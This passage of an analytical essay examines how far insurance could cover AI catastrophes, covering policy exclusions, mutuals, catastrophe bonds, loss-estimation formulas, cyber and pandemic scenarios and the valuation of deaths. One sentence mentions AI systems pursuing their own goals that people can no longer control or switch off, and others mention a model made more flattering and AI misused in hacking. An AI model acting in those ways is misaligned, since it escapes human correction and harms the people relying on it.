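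The effect of an exclusion also depends on how broadly one reads it. Leung and colleagues coded Berkley's exclusion as removing cover for 39 of the 55 threats and Verisk's for only three, but they note that a court could apply Verisk's wording to many more.

An older table suggests that much less AI risk is covered. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, adapted it from work by Aon, and CSIS reproduces it. It compares 14 categories of AI risk with eight main types of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these are probably losses that the policy never covered, such as patent infringement under a general liability policy, so they are not evidence of 90 new AI exclusions. The table also deals with mainstream corporate insurance, whereas more than half of the items in Leung and colleagues' list are products that insurers market specifically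 for AI.

The most useful result for catastrophes is that Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the build-up of losses across many insurers when one widely used model fails. A customer might still have a valid claim after such a failure, but none of the products they listed would let its insurer limit the total claims from all its customers.

### How far supply could grow

Trout's 2025 article considers a law that would make leading developers insure against specific catastrophic risks. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few insurers would offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout thinks cover for much more than $500 million would probably be unavailable.

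At those prices, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with at most $2.5 million at typical cyber prices. Ignoring expenses and investment income, an insurer that charges 10% of the limit breaks even if it pays out in full once every ten years. Insurers probably don't expect disasters that often, and are more likely charging extra because they know so little about the risk.

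Trout and colleagues sound much more optimistic in their 2026 report. They think explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data, build catastrophe models and agree on policy wording. A customer would buy that much cover through a tower, in which different insurers cover successive layers of the loss. If each insurer took $50 million, a $2 billion tower would need 40 of them.

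Trout, the lead author of the 2026 report, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and runs a certification standard for AI agents. AIUC would benefit if companies considered their existing policies unreliable and bought dedicated cover instead. Rosanes reports that some people in the industry have raised this conflict of interest. The other authors include staff of insurers, brokers and universities, but the report states that they do not necessarily endorse all of its claims.

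The two forecasts could both be right because they describe different kinds of cover. The $500 million is for a developer's catastrophic risks under current conditions, while the billions are for businesses that use AI agents, several years from now and only if insurers cooperate.

There is demand for AI cover. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to grow from narrow policies into a mainstream product. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers can move faster by testing customers' systems instead of waiting for years of claims data. That might work for common failures, which tests can reproduce. The approach is less convincing for catastrophes, because insurers would have few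 or no real ones to check the tests against.

Insurers have enough capital to offer large towers, since $2 billion is less than 0.2% of US insurers' surplus. But one failure could trigger many towers at once. If 1,000 companies each had $2 billion of cover and all relied on the same model, insurers would have committed $2 trillion, more than their whole surplus. They would probably sell that many towers only if they excluded failures of the shared model. Limits in the billions could therefore be common by 2030, and insurers could still pay very little when a shared model fails, which is the kind of event that would cause the largest losses.

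### A mutual that developers own

Developers could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as US nuclear operators already do. Dattani, who works for AIUC, proposes one for leading AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). Trout made a similar proposal earlier.

Suppose six developers each put $2 billion into a mutual. If one of them caused a disaster and owed $10 billion, the mutual could pay the full amount from its $12 billion. The other five would have lost most of their contributions because of a competitor's mistake, which gives them a strong reason to inspect each other's safety practices beforehand. They also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer, and Trout suggests they could lend engineers to the mutual.

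A mutual adds little to what the developers could already pay between them, because its capital comes from them. It does set money aside before a disaster and makes richer developers share the losses of poorer ones. But with only six members, it could not spread a large loss widely, and a single event might hurt all of them if customers lost trust in AI.

Trout doubts that developers will set up a mutual voluntarily. The proposed law would require them to carry about $2 billion or more of cover and bar them from meeting this requirement through captives, insurers that a company owns and uses only for itself. If they still failed to form a mutual, the government could make ordinary insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Premiums would be higher, but the association would bring in insurers' capital as well as the developers' own.

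### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside investors. But each bond has to be fully backed by cash, as Mariah Re was, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies. Investors charge a high price for tying up cash this way. Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. A $10 billion AI bond would be equal to about 15% of the entire catastrophe bond market.

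The bond would also need a trigger, the measurable event that makes investors pay. Leung and colleagues list candidates including an outage at a model provider, the withdrawal of a model and insurance claims reaching a set amount, but the market hasn't accepted any of them. An outage is easy to measure but may cause little harm, and a bond tied to outages would pay nothing if a model stayed online but caused enormous harm by giving subtly wrong medical advice for months. A trigger based on claims would avoid this mismatch, but lawsuits would delay payment.

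Investors also know much less than developers about how dangerous a model is. They would have to either pay for an expensive assessment before investing or charge more in case the model is more dangerous than it seems.

### Developers' own money

The largest developers could pay much more from their own funds than their insurers have promised. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so a $20 billion liability would be very unlikely to bankrupt any of them. Smaller developers are less certain to be able to pay, because much of their value is in algorithms and staff, which are hard to turn into cash for claims, particularly once staff have started leaving. Anthropic was in this group in 2025 but has since gone public, so it can raise money more easily.

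Some developers have considered setting investors' money aside in captive insurers. CSIS describes a captive as a partition of the company's balance sheet, because the parent company supplies its capital. A captive adds new money only if it buys reinsurance from an outside company.

A company's market value is a poor guide to what it could pay after causing a disaster. Suppose a developer with a market value of $500 billion needs to raise $50 billion by selling new shares. Before the disaster, the buyers would get about 9% of the company. If the disaster cut its value to $100 billion, they would want a third. If they expected the claims to exceed the company's value, they would not buy, and the victims would have to share whatever was left with its other creditors.

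Other developers' shares would probably fall too, weakening a mutual's members just when it needed more money from them. Insurers' investments would also lose value, even at insurers that had excluded AI from every policy they sold. Trout and colleagues report that since ChatGPT launched, leading AI-related companies have produced about three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

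## Estimating losses from AI failures and cyberattacks

Policy limits cap what insurers could owe after an AI catastrophe, but what they would actually owe depends on how large the losses are and who suffers them. No AI failure has yet cost as much as a major hurricane, so analysts have to invent a scenario and work out its cost. They choose a system that many firms share and count the firms that couldn't manage without it. They then estimate how long each firm would be disrupted, what it would lose per day and what it would spend on recovery. Finally, they add knock-on losses at other firms, such as customers waiting for parts. As a formula:

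Economic loss = F × u × (d × l + r) × (1 + k)

F is the number of firms that depend on the system, and u is the share of them with no working backup. Each firm without a backup loses l dollars a day for the d days it takes to get back to normal, and spends r dollars on recovery. Knock-on losses are a fraction k of these direct losses.

### A failure at a model provider

Suppose the models of one large AI provider stop working, along with every product built on them. The two sets of assumptions below are guesses. The last two columns show what happens if only one assumption changes.

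| Assumption | Low | High | Low total if only this rises | High total if only this falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that depend on the provider | 100,000 | 200,000 | $2.0 billion | $70 billion |
| Share with no working backup | 20% | 50% | $2.5 billion | $56 billion |
| Days until a firm is back to normal | 1 | 10 | $5.5 billion | $32 billion |
| Loss per firm per day | $20,000 | $60,000 | $2.0 billion | $60 billion |
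| Recovery cost per firm | $20,000 | $100,000 | $3.0 billion | $124 billion |
| Knock-on losses, relative to direct losses | 25% | 100% | $1.6 billion | $87.5 billion |
| **Total economic loss** | **$1.0 billion** | **$140 billion** | | |

In the low case, 20,000 firms lose $40,000 each, and knock-on losses add a quarter. In the high case, 100,000 firms lose $700,000 each, and knock-on losses double the total. No single assumption differs by more than a factor of ten, but the totals differ by a factor of 140. The high total is not absurd, since even if all the firms were American, their lost income of $6 billion a day would be about 7% of US output.

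Duration changes the result most in both directions, partly because it has the widest range in the table, but a wide range seems right. In 2025, OpenAI made one of its models more flattering and took a week to reverse the change, according to Trout and colleagues. A provider could also lose permission to offer a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been on sale for three days in June 2026 when the US government forced its withdrawal, and it was unavailable until July 1. Few firms can have come to rely on it in three days, but a similar order against an older model could disrupt thousands of firms for weeks.

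The formula uses the same loss for the tenth day as for the first, which is unrealistic. Daily losses would fall at firms that found workarounds after a day or two, and rise at firms that ran out of cash or lost customers for good.

The number of working backups is also hard to estimate. Trout and colleagues report that most companies that build AI applications keep a backup with a second provider. But three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on, so a firm's main model and its backup could fail together. If the largest provider failed, its customers would all turn to its competitors at once, and those competitors might not have enough spare computing power.

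A model that keeps running but gives wrong answers could be worse than an outage, because firms wouldn't know that they needed to switch. *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), a stress test from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes a version of this problem. In the scenario, a saboteur works inside a company whose database software has half the world market and 300,000 business customers. A routine update spreads small errors through customers' data, and 15 months pass before anyone traces them to the software. By then the errors are in the backups too. A firm that lost $1,000 a day over those 15 months would lose about $450,000 in total, three quarters of what a firm loses in income during the ten-day outage.

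### How losses build up across policies

Insurers would need to know which of their customers rely on the same model, and for what. Ruffle and colleagues estimated this kind of reliance for each industry by combining the share of companies that used the database with a score from 1 to 10 for how central it was to their work. Mining companies scored 1 because they can keep digging when a database fails. Drug companies scored 9 because they use databases to run clinical trials, where an error could put a dangerous drug on the market. The researchers then multiplied each company's revenue by its combined score to get its "revenue at risk".

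The same information about AI is hard to get. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what it uses Claude for. One company may use it to polish emails and another to approve payments. Insurers can ask, but the answers soon go out of date. An insurer could therefore estimate the number of affected customers reasonably well and still be badly wrong about the loss per customer.

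Laux and colleagues work for CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers. They sort AI losses into six groups:

- legal claims over how a company built or trained a model
- bad information that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself
- physical harm
- attacks that use AI or exploit it
- failures in the chain of suppliers behind an AI product

They consider supplier failures among the most systemic, because one failure could affect every user of a model at once. Most of the groups could also produce claims under several kinds of policy. For example, if a faulty model gave the same bad engineering advice to hundreds of firms, the claims could fall under professional liability, product liability and property policies, possibly at different insurers. An insurer that tracked AI only in its cyber policies would miss most of the claims.

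The broker Gallagher Re reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, warning that a flaw in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated customers, according to the Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*. Bolivar adds in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that suppliers' contracts often leave the loss with the companies that use AI.

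Both firms would gain if insurers worried more about AI. CyberCube could sell more models, and Gallagher Re makes its money by arranging reinsurance. Gallagher Re also wrote its report with Testudo, which sells AI liability cover. Their account of how losses spread is still convincing, because it follows from the small number of providers. But neither report estimates the dollar cost of an AI catastrophe, so they don't help in choosing between the low and high cases.

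### Three losses that have happened

Real events provide a rough check on the assumptions. Of three of the largest technology losses on record, two did not involve AI, and AI's importance in the third is disputed.

| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | About $3 billion | None |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion at the Fortune 500 alone | About $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion | None |
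| Binance theft, 2026 | About $6.3 billion stolen | No public estimate | Disputed |

NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine and disrupted ports from Mumbai to Los Angeles (Insurance Journal, 2019). The White House estimated the losses at $10 billion. Insurers bore an unusually large share, mostly under property policies that did not mention cyberattacks. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied because Western governments had blamed Russia, but courts in New Jersey sided with Merck. In an AI catastrophe, too, most of the money could come from insurers that hadn't meant to cover it.

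In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some airlines took days to recover. Customers can therefore be disrupted for much longer than a supplier takes to fix a fault.

The $5.4 billion estimate excludes Microsoft and comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud outages and insures against them. CyberCube estimated the insured losses soon after the outage. Trout and colleagues put total US losses at "some tens of billions", but one of the two articles they cite has the $5.4 billion figure in its headline. Losses at smaller companies could explain the difference, but only if they were several times those of the Fortune 500.

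In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism (2026) reported that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

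The theft is a poor model for an accumulation loss because only one company lost money. The theft also took existing wealth from its owners, while NotPetya and CrowdStrike interrupted production, so its cost to the wider economy may be well below $6.3 billion. But it shows that one company can lose more in a single attack than 100,000 firms would lose in a mild outage.

All three losses are in the billions, much closer to the low case than to the high one. They don't rule out the high case, because the worst event in a decade or so is weak evidence about the worst in a century, and because far more firms will depend on AI models as companies delegate more work to them.

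### Why insurers owe so little of the total

Insurers would not pay most of the $140 billion in losses in the high case. Suppose 30% of the affected firms have a policy that covers failures at an outside technology supplier. The policy pays recovery costs and, from the second day, lost income, with a limit of $250,000 for this kind of failure.

| Part of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Knock-on losses at other firms, which these policies don't cover | $70.0 billion |
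| Lost income on the first day | $6.0 billion |
| Remaining losses of firms without this cover | $44.8 billion |
| Losses above the policy limits | $11.7 billion |
| Insured loss | $7.5 billion |

Insurers owe about 5% of the economic loss. If the disruption lasted 20 days instead of 10, the economic loss would rise to $260 billion, but insurers would still owe $7.5 billion because every policy would already have reached its limit. In the low case, firms recover before the cover for lost income begins, so insurers owe only $120 million in recovery costs. If insurers had excluded failures of the model provider, they would owe nothing in either case.

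Published scenarios for cyberattacks show similar gaps between economic and insured losses. *Business Blackout* (2015), a Lloyd's stress test also by the Cambridge center, describes an attack on the US power grid that damages 50 generators and cuts power to 93 million people. Lloyd's put the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, of which insurers would pay $21.4 billion, or 9%. In the most extreme version, the cost exceeds $1 trillion and insurers pay $71.1 billion, or about 7%. The economic totals include direct damage, lost sales, supply chain losses and long-term economic effects, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015).

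Insurance does sometimes cover knock-on losses, however. According to Global Reinsurance's *Insurance claims could hit $71bn*, the largest group of claims in the extreme version of the blackout, up to $25.4 billion, comes from companies whose own property is undamaged but whose supplier has failed. If many firms had such cover for their AI suppliers, part of the $70 billion in the table's first row would be insured.

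Insurers would cover a slightly higher share of the losses in a 2019 scenario in which malicious software spreads by email. Insurance Journal reported that the scenario would cause economic losses of $85 billion to $193 billion and insured losses of $10 billion to $27 billion, or 12% to 14% of the economic losses. The policies in the scenario had limits of $500,000 to $200 million. For comparison, insurers paid 49% of the losses from natural catastrophes in 2025.

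### Modeled cyber catastrophes

A cloud outage is the closest well-studied analogue to a failure at a model provider. Lloyd's (2017) modeled one with Cyence, a risk analytics firm, and estimated an average economic loss of $4.6 billion for the mildest version and $53 billion for the most severe. Lloyd's noted that the larger figure was about the cost of Superstorm Sandy in 2012. Financial Tribune reported that the uncertainty around that figure ran from $15 billion to $121 billion, a roughly eightfold range even with the severity of the outage fixed.

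Lloyd's 2023 payments-system scenario has much larger numbers because it measures GDP at risk. Its $3.5 trillion total is an average over three levels of severity.

| Severity | Chance given by Lloyd's | Return period given by Lloyd's | GDP at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | 30 years | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | 200 years | About $9 trillion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | 1,000 years | $16 trillion |

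The $9 trillion is the value that gives a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. The United States would lose more than any other country, $1.1 trillion in the average case.

The first two columns of numbers are inconsistent. Lloyd's describes the percentages as chances over the next five years, but a 3.32% chance over five years corresponds to a return period of about 150 years. It matches a 30-year return period only if it is an annual chance. If the percentages are annual, the chance of some version of the attack within five years would be about 18% instead of 4%, and the five-year expected loss would be more than four times the $140 billion Lloyd's published. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* repeats the 3.3% alongside the 30-year figure. It also cites British government research that found a catastrophic attack on the financial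 system unlikely.

Insurers use separate models to estimate what they would owe. They often focus on the 1-in-200-year loss, the level for which European regulators require them to hold capital. In 2023, Guy Carpenter compared three commercial models of the US cyber insurance market. The models gave 1-in-200-year insured losses of roughly $16 billion to $33 billion, which is less than 3% of US insurers' current surplus.

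The severe payments attack also has a return period of 200 years, but its $9 trillion loss isn't comparable with these figures. It is lost output worldwide over five years, while the insurers' models cover only claims in one country under one type of policy. Most of the insured losses from NotPetya fell under other types of policy. The models also date from before companies began to rely on AI agents, so a 1-in-200-year loss today could be considerably higher.

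### The claim that $100 billion of damage could cost trillions

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP. In one passage, they mean US GDP over five years. In another, they make the weaker claim that GDP at risk for North America and Europe together could reach the trillions. In Lloyd's average case, those two regions lose a combined $2.1 trillion.

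The stronger claim is based on two sources, the database scenario and *Business Blackout*. The standard version of the database scenario puts $4.5 trillion of GDP at risk worldwide, and the most extreme version, in which the errors go unnoticed for two years, puts $15 trillion at risk. By the same measure, the financial crisis that began in 2007 cost $20 trillion. The loss in the standard version equals 8% of one year's world output, and 8% of today's $30 trillion US economy would be $2.4 trillion.

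But the $100 billion doesn't come from that scenario, whose loss estimates include no total for direct damage. Ruffle and colleagues used companies' revenue at risk only to decide which countries would suffer more. They set the overall size of the shock separately, by choosing how far productivity, share prices and consumption would fall, and ran those falls through a model of the world economy. For three of the four versions, they multiplied the same shocks by 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The loss estimates in the trillions therefore follow from an assumption about how much trust people would lose in computers. Ruffle and colleagues also put the chance of such an event at about 1% a year, but described that figure as very approximate.

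Turning $100 billion into $2 trillion requires a multiple of 20, but *Business Blackout* supports a smaller one. In the most extreme version of its scenario, the United States loses a little over $1 trillion, about 14 times the $71.1 billion in insurance claims. The multiple of direct losses is probably lower, because many of those losses would be uninsured. The comparison with September 11 provides even less support for a multiple of 20, since by Trout and colleagues' own figures the total cost was less than three times the direct loss.

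Estimates based on lost growth can also reach several trillion dollars. Trout and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will raise US GDP by up to 5.4% over ten years. Suppose that gain would have arrived evenly in an economy that otherwise grows 2% a year. If a disaster stopped all of it for five years, the country would produce about $2.6 trillion less than forecast over that time. If the disaster only delayed AI adoption by a year, the loss would be about $0.9 trillion.

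So the claim holds if a disaster almost completely halts the spread of AI for years. Trout and colleagues think this could happen, because insurers would withdraw cover, regulators would impose restrictions and investors would pull out. They compare it to the decline of nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident. But giving up AI would be much harder for companies that already depend on it than cancelling unbuilt reactors was for utilities, so a delay of a year or two seems more likely than a halt.

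The amount of direct damage has little to do with any of this. A $10 billion disaster that killed many people might frighten the public more than a $100 billion outage. So it would be wrong to apply the claim's multiple of 20 to other losses, such as the $140 billion in the model provider example.

The lost trillions would affect insurers mainly through their investments. In the standard version of the database scenario, US share prices end up 27% below the forecast. Shares in unaffiliated companies make up 18% of US insurers' cash and investments, so a fall of that size would cost them about 5% of the total.

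## Estimating losses from AI disasters with mass deaths

An AI disaster that killed many people could cost society far more than one that only stopped businesses from working, but insurers would probably owe a small share of the total. The total depends heavily on the value assigned to each death. US government departments currently use about $14 million per death. The families of people killed on September 11 received less than half of that on average, after adjusting for inflation.

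In an AI-assisted pandemic, someone would use AI to help create or spread a disease. The losses would include deaths, lasting illness among survivors, and lost economic output from people staying at home. A long failure of power or other essential services would kill less directly, through heat, unsafe water and hospitals that can't treat patients. Some experts also worry about AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people can no longer control or switch off.

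Losses from the last possibility are the hardest to estimate. The earlier estimate for a model provider's failure multiplied daily losses by the number of days until firms recovered, but if nobody could stop the system, there would be no obvious number of days to use. Analysts can still estimate the cost of a given number of deaths, whatever caused them.

### Two ways to value a death

US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $141 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.1 million to prevent one expected death. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central value as $14.1 million, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation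 calculates a value of $14.2 million using the method in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

The wide range comes from the underlying research, a review of which produced values from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars. The health department has since raised them by about 55% for inflation and higher incomes. Putting a dollar value on deaths has also become politically contested. In January 2026, the law firm Foley Hoag's *There's No Such Thing As "Cost" Analysis Or "Benefit" Analysis* discussed a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration planned to stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of air-quality standards. In March, both departments still had current values for a death.

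Courts and insurers base compensation for a death mainly on what the person would have earned and what the family has suffered, and they pay only if somebody is liable or a policy covers the death. The best-documented large example is the fund that Congress created 11 days after the September 11 attacks. According to *Final Report of the Special Master* (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, 2016), it paid $7.05 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. The average award for a death was just over $2 million. Individual awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, according to Fox News' *White House Praises 9/11 Victims Fund*, partly because the fund replaced lost earnings and some victims had earned much more than others.

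The fund subtracted life insurance and similar payments from each award, so $2 million understates what families received. RAND's *Compensating the Victims of 9/11* counts money from all sources and puts the average at $3.1 million per civilian killed or seriously injured. The government paid 69% of this, insurers 23% and charities 8%. US consumer prices have risen by about 70% since the fund finished its work in 2004, so the same compensation would now be about $5.3 million, including about $1.2 million from insurers.

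| Deaths | Value of a statistical life, central | Low to high | Compensation from all sources | Insurers' part of the compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per death | $14.1 million | $6.6 million to $21.5 million | $5.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 10,000 | $141 billion | $66 billion to $215 billion | $53 billion | $12 billion |
| 1 million | $14.1 trillion | $6.6 trillion to $21.5 trillion | $5.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
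| 10 million | $141 trillion | $66 trillion to $215 trillion | $53 trillion | $12 trillion |

The value of a statistical life is the better measure of how much a society should spend to prevent a disaster, while compensation better indicates who would owe what afterward. The two should not be added together, because that would count each death twice.

The figures in the compensation columns are probably too high for most AI disasters. After September 11, Congress chose to pay families regardless of who was at fault, and it might not do so again for a million deaths. RAND's 23% presumably includes life insurance, which draws on different companies' capital. Insurers can also owe much less per death when nobody is clearly liable. A family that loses someone in a pandemic would struggle to prove where the infection came from, and would then need a defendant with money, but a terrorist group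 has no liability policy. The family could sue the AI developer, but the developer's insurers would owe nothing beyond their policy limits.

Some jury awards are far higher than these averages. Exlitem, a website that collects verdicts, reports that a Florida jury awarded $329 million after a Tesla whose driver had switched on Autopilot hit and killed a 22-year-old woman. At that rate, 10,000 deaths would cost $3.3 trillion, but the award can't be used as an average because almost any defendant would be bankrupt after the first few thousand verdicts. Legislators can also limit payouts. The law that created the September 11 fund barred it from considering punitive damages and capped the airlines' liability at their insurance limits, even for families who sued.

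The dollar value assigned to each life can also change conclusions about past events. Trout and colleagues value the lives lost on September 11 at less than $5 million each. At $14.1 million each, those deaths would come to about $42 billion, and the total cost of the attacks would be about twice the direct loss instead of nearly three times.

### What Covid-19 cost the United States

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, so it gives the table's middle row a real counterpart. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that it would cost the country $16 trillion. Cutler and Summers (2020), in *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"*, show how they reached that number:

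- **Lost output:** They took the gap between the official forecasts of US output made before and after the pandemic began, and added it up to 2030.
- **Deaths:** They expected 625,000 deaths and valued each at $7 million.
- **Lasting illness:** They expected 3.2 million people to survive severe disease and a third of them to have lasting complications. They valued each of those cases at 35% of a life.
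- **Mental health:** They counted 79 million adults with new symptoms of anxiety or depression, at $20,000 each for one year.

Eighteen months later, Institute for Progress' *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) redid the calculation with better data.

| Part of the cost | Cutler and Summers, 2020 | Institute for Progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion |
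| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | $3.3 trillion to $6.5 trillion |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion to $2.9 trillion |
| Mental health | $1.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion to $6.3 trillion |
| Lost schooling | Not counted | $0.8 trillion to $1.7 trillion |
| Economic cost of relief programs | Not counted | $1.0 trillion to $1.9 trillion |
| **Total** | **About $16 trillion** | **$10 trillion to $22 trillion** |

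The institute's central estimate was also about $16 trillion, but this agreement is mostly luck. Helped by government spending, the economy recovered much faster than forecasters had expected, which cut the largest item by at least $5 trillion. Higher estimates for mental health and the two new items made up the difference. Quoting $16 trillion as lost output therefore overstates that loss by a factor of about seven or more.

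For comparison, insurers paid about $40 billion in Covid-19 claims worldwide, or 0.25% of the estimated cost to the United States alone.

Cutler and Summers valued each death at $7 million, about half the health department's current value of $14.1 million. Using the higher value would raise their figure for deaths to $8.8 trillion. But Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who had fewer years left to live. The institute assumed that the average victim would otherwise have lived another 10 to 14 years, and its figures come to between $3 million and $5 million per death. Silva, Goosby and Reid (2023), in *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America*, estimated the loss from a million deaths at $3.57 trillion, using a different method based on national income growth and the value of the lives lost.

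The health department also values one year of life at $611,000, with future years discounted at 3%. By that measure, the loss from a death that shortens someone's life by 14 years is about $7 million, while the loss from the death of a typical 40-year-old is the full $14.1 million. An AI-assisted pandemic might kill people of different ages than Covid-19 did, and that alone could easily change the loss from a million deaths by a factor of two.

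A deadlier disease could also do far more economic damage. *Lloyd's human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (2024) gives a range of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion in lost world output over five years. The worst version assumes a disease that kills more than 5% of the people known to have caught it, for which Lloyd's lists no precedent. Covid-19 is its example for the middle version, which has a fatality rate below 1%. These figures measure only lost GDP. Adding the value of the deaths would raise them greatly, but it would count some of the lost output twice, because the amount people will pay to stay alive partly reflects their own future income.

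### Blackouts that last for weeks

The power-grid scenario in *Business Blackout* is the most detailed model of a cyberattack on an essential service. Lloyd's and the Cambridge center modeled three versions, which differ mainly in how long repairs take.

| Time until 90% of the region has power | Direct losses from the lack of power | US output lost over five years | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
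| 2 weeks | $61 billion | $243 billion | $21.4 billion |
| 3 weeks | $130 billion | $544 billion | $40.0 billion |
| 4 weeks | $223 billion | $1,024 billion | $71.1 billion |

Doubling the length of the blackout more than quadruples the lost output, partly because the four-week scenario damages twice as many generators and leaves more people without power on any given day. Indirect losses also grow faster than direct ones as companies relocate and foreign investors go elsewhere.

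Insured losses more than triple as the blackout lengthens. Policies that cover a power supplier's failure typically pay only after a waiting period of 28 days, or sometimes 7 or 14, and most large sites have backup generators, so few of them claim in a short blackout. As generators run out of fuel and more waiting periods end, claims under this cover rise from $6.8 billion to $25.5 billion.

The researchers had to make several legal guesses. They assumed that courts would treat burned-out generators as fire damage, which most of these policies cover, even though a cyberattack caused it. They also assumed that policies with one common cyber exclusion would pay nothing. If insurers convinced courts that the damage did not count as fire damage, they could avoid paying much of the $25.5 billion.

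The scenario includes deaths in nursing homes during the summer heat, failures of hospital generators and a chemical leak that makes 10,000 people ill. But the estimate of insured losses leaves out compensation for deaths and injuries because the researchers expected relatively few deaths and injuries. Suppose the two-week version killed 10,000 people. At $14.1 million each, the deaths would add $141 billion to an economic loss of $243 billion. If insurers paid as much per death as they did after September 11, insured losses would rise from $21.4 billion to about $33 billion.

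They might well pay less than that. US regulators largely shield power companies from lawsuits by their customers, so families would have to sue a nursing home, a hospital or a supplier of faulty control software instead, and many would have no promising defendant.

Even in the worst version of the scenario, most of the power is back within a month. A blackout lasting several months would be a different kind of disaster, because water, fuel and medicine all depend on electricity. As an illustration, if such a blackout killed 1% of the 93 million people who lose power in the scenario, 930,000 would die, close to the number of Americans who died in the pandemic. The scenario includes no estimate of deaths for a blackout of any length.

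### Evidence that AI could cause such events

No AI failure or AI-assisted attack has yet killed people on this scale, so the evidence consists of expert opinion, tests of AI models and smaller incidents. This evidence differs a lot between the three kinds of disaster.

For pandemics, Trout and colleagues report that many experts and leading developers warn that AI could help terrorists use biological weapons. Developers' findings give this some support. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic (2026) treated that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for known types of weapons. In November 2026, the company judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgment but doubted that such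 tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The best evidence against the warning is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The trial had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, and help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that practical skill is an obstacle that good written advice doesn't remove, so tests that only ask models questions about biology could overstate the danger.

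The trial is good evidence that AI had not made biological weapons easy for beginners by 2025, but weak evidence about what a trained group could do in 2027. It used models from the middle of 2025, which are now far behind the best ones, and it did not test people who already had laboratory training, who seem more likely to succeed with or without AI. A trial of this size could also miss a moderate benefit from AI.

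The evidence is more direct for attacks on essential services, because attackers have already used AI in real operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers who had used Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in spying on dozens of targets. The following April it announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The attackers in *Business Blackout* need a team of hired programmers, advice from power engineers and many months of preparation, and their software can still damage generators at only about a tenth of the sites it infects. AI could reduce the number of skilled people such an attack requires.

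Mythos also helps defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to fix 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Anthropic had given operators of critical infrastructure early access to help them defend their systems. The risk depends a lot on whether power and water companies can repair their systems as quickly as a browser maker can. Stealing data is much easier than keeping a region without power for months. *Business Blackout* itself warns insurers against treating the threat as unlimited.

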